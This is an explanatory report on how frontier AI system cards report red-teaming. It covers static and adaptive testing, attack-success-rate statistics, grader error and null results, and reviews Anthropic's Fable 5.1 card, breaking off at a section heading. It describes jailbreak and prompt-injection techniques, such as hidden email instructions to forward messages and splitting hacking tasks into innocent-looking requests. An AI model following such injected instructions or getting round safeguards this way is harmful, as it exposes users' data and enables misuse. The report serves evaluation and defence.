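# How adequately frontier AI system cards report red-teaming

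## What is a system card, and what is adaptive testing?

A system card is a public report in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, which safety tests the developer ran, and what protections the model has in use. Large AI companies usually publish one with each major new model. Part of the card covers red-teaming, in which people or software deliberately try to make the model or its protections fail. Most readers cannot repeat those attempts, so they depend on what the developer chose to report.

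A system card may also be called a model card or a safety card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) group all three as "model reports" in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. They see little consistency in how much detail these reports contain. The intended readers are mainly governments and independent experts, who may be too cautious about a model, or not cautious enough, if they lack good evidence.

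Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models together, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its 2026 card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed account of its work to understand and reduce the model's safety risks before release.

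### From model cards to system cards

The format began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They were concerned that models worked less well for some groups than for others. Commercial face recognition, for example, made more errors on darker-skinned women, and such faults had been discovered only once the products were in use. A model card would therefore break test results down by group, such as age, race or sex, and by combinations of these. It was meant for readers ranging from engineers and policymakers to the people affected by a model's decisions. The proposed card had nine headings, from intended use to caveats, but none covered deliberate attempts to break the model.

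Model cards caught on, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzes some 32,000 of them. OpenAI meanwhile adopted the broader term "system card". It published one for DALL·E 2, an image generator that it began showing to a limited number of trusted users in April 2022, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) explains that the company's analysis often covers the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, and not the model alone. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, published later that year, links back to the DALL·E 2 card.

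Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights. Fable is on general release with extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic relaxes some of those protections in Mythos for customers it has vetted. A test of one configuration does not show how easily an attacker could misuse the other, so a reader has to check which one the testers attacked.

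By 2026 a card could be much longer than the original one or two pages. Anthropic's September card has more than 200 pages, and its two sections on resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection (both explained below) fill about a dozen of them. Cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9 and had a list of corrections by June 11. OpenAI added a section to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) more than eight months after the model's release. For some later models, OpenAI publishes a supplement to an existing card, such as the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

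### The vocabulary

A harmless made-up example can illustrate most of the terms. Suppose a newspaper offers a chatbot that gives hints for the daily crossword but must never give an answer.

The chatbot's safeguards are everything the newspaper does to keep solutions from getting out. The engineers might train the chatbot to refuse, add a classifier (a separate program that screens messages) to block any reply containing a solution, and have staff check the logs for users who seem to be cheating. OpenAI describes similar layers of protection: it trains the model to refuse, puts classifiers around it, and later detects and disrupts abusive users.

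To red-team the chatbot, the newspaper hires five crossword solvers and gives them a weekend to get answers out of it. One of them claims to be the puzzle's editor checking proofs, and the chatbot gives the answer to 14 across. This is a jailbreak, an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. OpenAI's GPT-5 card uses the term more loosely, for prompts that *try* to get round a model's refusals, whether or not they succeed, so a count of "jailbreaks tested" can be very different from a count of "jailbreaks found".

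If the same editor story also works for every other clue in the newspaper's archive, the solver has a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many forbidden requests in a domain. Anthropic uses this breadth as one of four measures of a jailbreak's severity. The others are how much the technique adds to what an attacker could already do, how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it.

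In the examples so far, the user is the attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while doing a job for somebody else. Suppose the crossword chatbot can look things up online, and a fan site contains an invisible instruction for chatbots to recommend the site's own dictionary. A user who asks for a hint then gets an advertisement. Anthropic gives a more worrying example, in which an agent summarising an inbox reads an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of messages to a stranger. The attacker can send that email to a thousand inboxes without knowing who owns any of them.

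A grader then decides whether each attempt succeeded. The grader may be the crossword editor reading transcripts, a rule that looks for the solution in the chatbot's reply, or another language model with written instructions. The choice of grader can change the result. If the chatbot gives away five letters of a seven-letter word, the attack fails under the rule, but the editor will probably count it as a success. OpenAI used language models as graders for the jailbreak test in its GPT-5 card. For a separate test of factual errors in the same card, it compared its grading model with human checkers and found 75% agreement. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to catch more errors than the people did. That may well be right, but readers can assess it only because OpenAI reported the comparison.

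### Static test sets and adaptive testing

Suppose the newspaper's engineers now write 100 prompts that ask for a crossword answer in various ways and run them through a new filter, which blocks every one. The attack success rate, or share of attempts that work, is zero, and the engineers could truthfully announce that they had stopped 100% of attacks.

Then one of the hired solvers tests the same filter. Her first request fails. She guesses which word triggered the refusal, rephrases, fails again, changes something else, and gets the solution to 14 across on her ninth attempt. The filter was the same in both tests, but her ninth request depended on the eight refusals before it, while the hundredth prompt on the engineers' list would have been the same however the filter had responded to the other ninety-nine. If the engineers add her successful request to the list, they can soon report 101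 blocks out of 101, but she can look for another request that works.

The engineers' list is a static test set, a fixed collection of prompts or attacks that testers run unchanged on each model. The solver used adaptive testing, in which the attacker changes the next attempt based on how the system answered the last. The distinction doesn't depend on length, so a tester who scripts a ten-message conversation and never departs from the script is still running a static test.

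Static sets are still useful because they are cheap, anyone who has the list can rerun them, and identical prompts allow direct comparisons. OpenAI built automated tests for GPT-4 partly to compare versions of the model during training. But static sets become less informative as models improve. By the time of GPT-5, recent models did so well on OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests that the company said the set "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety. OpenAI had by then written a harder one.

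The same card shows that the two kinds of evidence can differ. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into a set of prompts, and the main GPT-5 reasoning model avoided unsafe output at least 99.5% of the time in all four categories of request. Microsoft's red team, which spent several weeks on the model, also found it highly resistant to generic, single-message jailbreaks. However, the team added that tailored attacks over several messages might occasionally succeed, though they took a lot of effort and generally produced only moderately harmful material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now puts static and multi-turn jailbreak tests under separate headings.

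A static set can also come from adaptive testing. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, runs public prompt injection competitions and built a benchmark from 1,804 of the contestants' attacks. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competition typically do worse on this benchmark than other models, because the attacks were tailored to them. It therefore reports scores only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but a good score may partly reflect that the attacks were not tailored to that model.

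Software can also do adaptive testing. Anthropic's internal "rewind-attacker" is a language model without the usual safety training that takes the role of a human red-teamer. It can call the target model up to 400 times per session. It is notified when the safeguards have blocked a request, and it can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. An automatic check then determines whether it reached its goal.

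### Why adaptive results are harder to report

An adaptive test is a search for attacks that work, and its outcome depends on who searches, for how long and with what access. Two teams can therefore attack the same model and honestly report opposite results.

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had chosen the more than 50 experts who red-teamed GPT-4 for their research or experience in particular risks. They tended to have higher education or industry backgrounds and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that this had probably influenced how they probed the model and which risks they noticed, and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. A list of 100 prompts also reflects the biases of whoever wrote it, but a reader who has the list can at least see them.

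Anthropic's September 2026 card reports something close to a controlled experiment on the effect of the attacker's skill. Gray Swan ran an automated prompt-injection attacker against Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and 9.26% of attempts succeeded. When Gray Swan repeated the test with a stronger version of the attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, the rate rose to 56.87%. Testing the model without the additional detectors Anthropic uses against prompt injection mattered about as much. With those detectors switched on, the two rates fell to 2.05% and 12.80%. All four rates are correct measurements of the same model in the same scenarios, though they range from 2% to 57%.

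These figures measure the system as Anthropic configured it for the test, and they provide very little evidence about Fable 5.1 on its own. Anthropic's classifiers had diverted many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the runs without the extra detectors came through that model. Anthropic also thinks the test favoured the attacker, because Gray Swan trained its software on the same scenarios used in the test, and real attackers seldom know their target so well or get so many tries. That seems a fair point, and readers could not have considered it if Anthropic had published only the percentage.

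A system card that fully describes a successful attack may help others repeat it, and one that fully describes a developer's defences may reveal their gaps. OpenAI gave roughly the second reason for leaving some of its protections against prompt injection out of the GPT-5 card. Some omissions are therefore reasonable, but outside readers cannot tell them apart from omissions made because tests went badly or nobody ran them.

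### Five questions to put to a card

The quality of a report is separate from the quality of the testing it describes. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard addresses only the reporting. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored existing reports on the same principle in *Audit Cards*, a proposal for describing the circumstances of AI evaluations. A report whose writers stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would earn full marks for that item. A company can describe a weak test in full detail, or summarise thousands of hours of excellent testing in a sentence, in which case the model may be safer than a reader has grounds to believe.

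Judging the report therefore comes down to what the developer has disclosed about five things.

1. *Attacks tried.* Which broad families of attack did the testers use, and did they adapt as they went or work from a fixed list?
2. *Attack budget.* How many hours, attempts, queries or dollars did the attackers have, and which safeguards were switched on while they worked? The arithmetic of success rates, and of tests that find nothing, depends on this.
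3. *Grader.* Who or what decided that an attempt had succeeded, by what definition, and did anyone check those decisions?
4. *Outside testers.* Which people or organisations beyond the developer's own staff tested the model, who chose and paid them, and how much access did they get?
5. *Omissions.* What has the developer left out, does it admit as much, and does it give a reason? "We withheld the details of two successful attacks because others could copy them" is an omission that a reader can work with.

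## What must a report state before its red-teaming result can be interpreted?

An attack success rate of 5% could mean that every kind of attack succeeds about one time in twenty, that a few kinds succeed every time, or that no attack succeeded and the grader wrongly counted some as successes. The arithmetic for telling these cases apart is fairly simple, but only the developer has the data it requires.

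### What the percentage counts

Suppose the newspaper's testers pick 100 crossword clues and try ten times to get each answer from the chatbot. Of the 1,000 attempts, 30 succeed, revealing the answers to 12 clues. The newspaper can truthfully report a success rate of 3% of attempts or 12% of clues.

Published rates usually count targets, as the 12% does. A target is one thing the attacker wants from the model, such as an answer to a particular forbidden request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the term "attack success rate" misleading, since most readers will take it to mean the share of attacks that work. The paper also found that researchers often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

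A report that counts broken targets must state its rule for combining the attempts on each one. Most testers count a target as broken if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, three attempts per target yield a success rate of 87.5% under the "any" rule and 12.5% under the "all" rule. The gap widens with more attempts.

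### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all of them fail. With *p* at 1%, a hundred attempts all fail 37% of the time, so the attacker succeeds 63% of the time.

That holds for a set of targets only if they are all equally hard to break. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 10% chance of success against one target in ten and no chance against the other nine. The success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but repeated attempts now help the attacker much less.

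| Attempts per target | All targets alike (1% per attempt) | One target in ten breaks at 10% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 10% |

A developer that publishes only the top row has not told readers which of these models it has.

Real results tend to fall between the two columns. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If every target were equally hard, the formula would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred, so some targets were evidently much harder than others. The single-attempt figure alone greatly understates the risk from a persistent attacker, but applying the formula to it overstates that risk.

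Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better extrapolation. They assume that the per-attempt chances for different targets follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of targets still unbroken after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where a small α means that many targets are nearly unbreakable. So if testers have measured the success rate within *n* attempts, they can estimate it for a larger number *N*:

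rate within *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − rate within *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

If attackers broke 40% of targets within 100 attempts and α was 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts would be 76%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per target to predict the rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. An outsider could make the same estimate from a system card only if the card gave the number of successes on each target. The fitted values hold only for one combination of attacker, model, grader and set of targets.

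All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but adaptive attackers learn from earlier attempts. The crossword solver's ninth request worked because she had learned from eight refusals. The developer can't reliably calculate her success rate at untested budgets from a formula, so it has to measure the rate at several budgets and publish each result.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the quantities that the two rates estimate. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures what it is meant to measure. In their medical analogy, nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

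Some researchers argue that red-teaming studies routinely compare attack success rates that were measured differently. In one published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, an attack that varied the model's sampling settings scored 89% and an automated prompt search scored 31%. But its researchers generated 392 responses per request for the settings attack and kept the most promising one, while they generated only one for the prompt search. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed 98% of the time over 392 responses.

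To test how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per request at each of 49 settings. The average success rate for one response stayed near 20%, except at the highest levels of randomness. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose much more as the model's output became more varied, so most of the attack's apparent effectiveness came from trying many times.

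They then sent 160 supposedly forbidden requests to a Llama 2 model unchanged, with no attack, 50 times each and with randomness turned up. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but the result is a reason to be suspicious of any success rate over many attempts that is reported without the rate for repeating the unchanged request.

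Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found something similar at an ordinary level of randomness. A small Llama 2 model gave no successful answer to any of 50 harmful requests when asked once. When they asked 100 times in the same words, their strictest grader found at least one success for half of the requests, and a rough check by hand found successes for 42%. They also reversed a ranking of two attacks. One attack beat the other by 64% to 32% under the original budgets, but lost by 16% to 66% when both were limited to five responses. The new limit also cut the number of parallel searches from five to one, so the budget may not explain the whole change. The exact figures for these small open models probably don't carry over to commercial ones, but the problem isn't specific to small models.

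The choice of test requests can also make a comparison misleading. Among the 160 "forbidden" requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, so a model would have looked unsafe for helpfully answering the other nine.

Their criticism applies when a developer turns red-teaming examples into a percentage and somebody compares it with another percentage. It doesn't apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples, because one working jailbreak proves that a jailbreak exists, however many attempts were made.

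### Grader error

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a model and 20 succeed, a true rate of 2%. The grader catches 80% of successes but also wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes. It counts 16 of the 20 real successes and about 29 of the 980 failures, so the developer reports 45 successes, or 4.5%. Nearly two thirds of those were failures. If the developer then fixed the model completely, repeating the test with the same grader would still give a success rate of 3%.

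In general,

reported rate = (catch rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

and anyone who knows the grader's two error rates can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from a 1978 paper:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected success rate is (4.54 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or 2%. However, the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the developer got the 3% by having people check 100 failed attempts, three of which the grader had wrongly counted as successes. The real false-alarm rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, and the corrected success rate anywhere from zero to about 5%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty and narrows as people check more examples.

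A grader can also distort a comparison between two models when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers each break half the time, and a grader that judges about 80% of each system's responses correctly. For one system, the grader catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the expected reported success rate is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the expected rate is 60%. A developer that checked its grader on last year's model may therefore mistake a change in writing style for a change in safety.

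Grading errors can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that puts requests into languages with little training data. It scored 96.0% with a grader that only looks for refusal phrases and 2.7% with a language model that judges how specific and convincing the answer is. They read 50 answers from one of the three models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. No single grader was consistently the strictest, though. Another attack scored 0% with a trained classifier and 37% with the language model.

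*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises a more general doubt about automated graders. The study collected 6,642 human labels on the output of four open models under five kinds of attack, and found that four widely used graders agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. In one case, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. However, people labelled only responses that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any grader gets right. Accuracy across a whole red-teaming exercise would be higher. But when few attacks work, borderline responses like those in the sample largely determine the success rate.

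A report can publish its grader's errors in very little space. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that process audio, does so with four numbers. People checked 500 responses and found that the grader had wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. With those error rates, a model that gave unsafe responses 2% of the time would be scored at about 15%, so readers can tell that the published rates are probably too high.

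False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1% false-alarm rate would mark 39.5% of unbroken targets as broken over 50 independent attempts per target. At the 3% rate in the example above, it would mark 78%. A grader that is good enough for single attempts can therefore be useless for measuring success within 50 attempts, unless people confirm the claimed successes.

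### Tests that find nothing

If testers make 300 random draws from a population of attacks and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the success rate in that population is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 attacks would fail only about 5% of the time. For other sample sizes, three divided by the number of draws gives the approximate upper bound. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios, which would put the upper bound at 2.3% if the scenarios were random draws.

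Much the same reasoning applies to searches measured in hours. Suppose a red team spends 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and finds none. If jailbreaks are found at a constant average rate, this result is still compatible with a rate of one per 333 hours, which would leave a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. At that rate, 42 people of the same ability working eight-hour days would find about one jailbreak a day on average.

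Neither bound carries over to a more skilled attacker. If 300 randomly chosen readers of the newspaper each try once to get an answer out of the crossword chatbot and all fail, we can infer that few such readers would succeed on one try. The professional solver might still succeed, because the test didn't sample from the population she belongs to. Testing more readers would tighten the bound for readers, but it still wouldn't apply to her. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because red-teamers learn as they go, and a technique that takes 1,200 hours of groundwork will produce no finds in the first 1,000.

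Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a null result should change a reader's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model produces harmful output at some rate *p* or at half that rate. After *n* prompts with no harm, the odds on the riskier hypothesis should be multiplied by

[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a reader is deciding whether a model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, a run with no harmful responses multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. A reader who gave the higher rate a 50% probability should lower it to 44%. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result should lower that probability from 50% to 7%.

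Kaur defends safety benchmarks against critics who find them nearly worthless, but only for common harms. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when the harm rate is 1%, and 46,049 when it is 1 in 10,000. The eight test suites in Kaur's audit have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven of them are big enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. None is big enough for that to hold at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Showing that one model is safer than another is harder still. Kaur estimates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

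These harm rates are assumptions, as Kaur acknowledges, and the number of prompts required depends on which rates are compared. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from zero takes about half as many prompts as distinguishing it from 0.5%. But the calculation treats prompts as independent, and test suites often contain near-duplicates. If prompts come in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 of them provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

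Kaur argues that an adaptive testing campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how likely the campaign was to succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptably safe one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, one failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If they are 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds only to two thirds, because the attackers would probably have broken a safe model too. A high success rate in past campaigns therefore does not by itself make the next failure reassuring.

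To estimate the chance that a red team breaks a vulnerable model, developers can run a positive control, which is the same campaign against a model they know to be vulnerable. Kaur notes that laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report how their red teams did against them. The chance of breaking an acceptably safe model is harder to measure, and Kaur's percentages are illustrations. A positive control is still worth reporting, because "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" would be much stronger evidence if the same team had broken an earlier set of safeguards in 20 hours.

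### Unlike metrics in one row

The technology news site VentureBeat compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's red-teaming results in a 16-row table. For coding, it lists attack success rates at one attempt of 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for o1, an older OpenAI model. At a glance, GPT-5 looks about nineteen times as easy to attack as Opus 4.5.

The 4.7% is the Gray Swan prompt-injection figure that The Decoder reported. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card lists that benchmark under tool use, separately from coding. The 89% failure rate comes from SPLX, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. It ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a business would normally supply. With a basic system prompt, the failure rate was 43%, according to an article from the United Nations University. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity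 news site, reports that the scenarios included jailbreaks and data theft, and that SPLX also scored "business alignment", which covers lapses such as promoting a competitor's products. The 89% is therefore not a coding result. VentureBeat describes the 5% for o1 as a single-attempt rate for malicious code.

So the row compares different attacks on differently protected systems, with different definitions of success. VentureBeat correctly warns further down that the attack surfaces, attempt counts and success criteria differ, but for that reason the numbers should not have been in one row. The same article has a much better comparison from Gray Swan's benchmark, where the single-attempt attack success rates were 4.7% for Opus 4.5, 12.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% for GPT-5.1, the successor to GPT-5. Anthropic's model still has the lowest rate, but GPT-5.1's is only about five times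 as high.

### The facts a report must state

The five questions to ask about a system card are broad. A reader needs eight narrower facts to do the calculations above, or to know that they don't apply.

1. *Threat model.* Who is the imagined attacker, and what would count as getting what they want? Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without asking whether anyone could use it or could have found it with a search engine.
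2. *System version and active safeguards.* Which version of the model did the testers attack, with what system prompt, and with which classifiers switched on?
3. *Attacker access.* Did the testers have only what an ordinary user has? Knowing when a classifier has blocked a message, or practising on the test scenarios beforehand, makes the job easier.
4. *Budget.* How many attempts did each target get, and how many people worked for how long? Ten people for 100 hours each may find different things from one person for 1,000. Success rates at several budgets are better than one.
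5. *Stopping rule.* Did the testers stop at the first success or at a limit set in advance? If a team stops at its first universal jailbreak, after 40 hours, then even with a constant rate of discovery the result is compatible with anything from one find per 11 hours to one per 1,580.
6. *Denominator.* Does the rate count attempts, targets or campaigns, how many were there, and how did the developer choose them? Kaur gives the example of an early Claude model card that reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. That supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and nobody can recover the share of responses that were harmful.
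7. *Grader and its error.* Besides naming the grader and its definition of success, the report should give its error rates. How often did it miss successes or raise false alarms when people checked it on this model's responses to these attacks?
8. *Uncertainty.* How wide is the confidence interval, does it include grader error, and how much did the result vary when the testers repeated the whole exercise?

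A developer can state all eight without describing a working attack. Kaur says that laboratories already hold the data needed to report a null result properly. That is probably too optimistic about grader checks and positive controls, which take extra work, but a developer knows how many attempts it made and when it stopped.

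## What do Anthropic's system cards disclose?

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a lot of detail about how hard people attacked the model, but much less about how anyone judged whether the attacks had worked. Anthropic names three outside firms, gives the number of attempts for most tests, and explains which safeguards were active, but gives no error rate for any of the graders in those tests.

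Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the new model's system card for newsletter readers. The card still covers cybersecurity in section 3 and prompt injection in section 5.2, as the June card for Fable 5 did, but the tests in those sections changed considerably between June and September.

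### Attacks on the cyber safeguards

Fable 5.1 screens for dangerous hacking requests in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second language model. Together, the two determine whether the conversation is blocked. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to the older model Claude Opus 4.8.

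Anthropic tests these safeguards itself with the rewind-attacker, the automated red-teamer that gets 400 calls per session. Its tasks include ransomware, data theft, attacks on known software flaws and self-replication. For the September card, Anthropic dropped two tasks that had stopped working, added seven, and ran the whole set eight times per model. It also reran three earlier models on the new tasks, so readers can compare the four. Anthropic shows the scores in a chart, but in the text it reports only that Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5. It upgraded the grader that checks whether the attacker cheated, but doesn't name the new one.

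The three outside firms also attacked Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak, but 11 "candidate breaks" |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could weaponise |
| Gray Swan, known software flaws | 24 scenarios | The model identified flaws and sometimes demonstrated them, but wrote no working exploit |
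| Gray Swan, questions in chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information on two dual-use queries |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a dual-use query is one that could serve attackers or defenders.

Only the Trajectory Labs row gives hours. If testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, 74 hours without one is compatible with a rate of one every 25 hours. For 10a Labs, Anthropic gives neither the hours nor the split between automated and manual prompts, and 6,700 prompts generated by a script are very different evidence from 6,700 written by an expert. For Gray Swan's two tests, Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts per scenario or query. It gives that number for Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests later in the same card, so it probably didn't leave the number out here to keep it secret.

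### Eleven candidate breaks

Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks, and Anthropic explains why it doesn't count any of them as a break of Fable 5.1. In one, the model found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers divided the task into smaller requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 never saw the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

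This is unusually good reporting. Anthropic could have written only "no working exploits", and few readers would have known to ask for more. The detail also lets readers disagree with the count. Anthropic's definition of jailbreaks includes "custom harnesses, and multi-agent pipelines", and an attacker who combines two models seems to be running something of that kind. A reader who counts every exploit to which Fable 5.1 contributed will get four successes.

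Whether the four cases matter depends on what the second model could have done alone. Anthropic writes that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided. That may be right, since the tasks involved publicly documented flaws, but the card reports no test of it. It would have been easy to give the second model the same four tasks without Fable 5.1's contributions and see how often it succeeded. Anthropic also doesn't state who reviewed the transcripts or whether Trajectory Labs agreed with the verdict.

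### Prompt injection

The September card is most informative on prompt injection. Each row below gives Fable 5.1's results with and without the extra detectors Anthropic uses against these attacks. "Shade" is Gray Swan's automated attacker.

| Test | Scenarios and attempts | Without detectors | With detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 scenarios, up to 15 attempts | 0.1% at one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | None given |
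| Coding, first Shade attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use, Shade | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% of attempts, no scenarios |

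In the browser row, the last column also includes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

For the Shade and browser tests, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken at least once, which are much more useful together than either is alone. Against the stronger coding attacker, the detectors stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They saved only two scenarios out of 40, though, so an attacker who can make 200 attempts is hardly worse off. The two figures also show that scenarios differ in difficulty. The first attacker failed to break nine of the 40, but would almost certainly have broken them all if every attempt in every scenario had a 9.26% chance of success.

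The ranking of two models can reverse when the attacker changes. Without the detectors, the first attacker succeeded on 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 (with extended reasoning on) and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker succeeded on 90.93% against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. A card that reported only the first attacker's results would have supported the conclusion that Opus 5 is safer for coding.

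Anthropic considers these tests generous to the attacker, which had trained on the same scenarios. But the first attacker was also at a disadvantage, because Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. In the run with the stronger attacker, every success came through Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker on older models too, the lack of successes against Fable 5.1 may be partly because the attacks were tailored to those models. The 2,826 requests also weren't a random sample, because they were the ones that the classifiers had let through.

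The Gray Swan benchmark and the browser test use ready-made attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security". In the browser test, it generated the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. The absence of successful attacks across 110 scenarios is therefore good evidence that old attacks no longer work, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who develops attacks against Fable 5.1 directly. In June, Anthropic placed browser use under a heading about "adaptive attackers". In September, it dropped the word "adaptive" from the heading and explained where the attacks came from.

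Anthropic discloses the least about its graders. It states that a program inside each browser-test environment checked whether the injection had worked, but it doesn't describe the grader for the other rows. It also gives no confidence intervals for any of the Shade or browser results, although its tables for ordinary harmful requests include them (94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, for harmless responses from Fable 5.1 without a system prompt). It does warn that the computer-use rates for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, two and five successes in 2,800 attempts, are too close to tell apart.

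### How a safeguard made coding attacks easier

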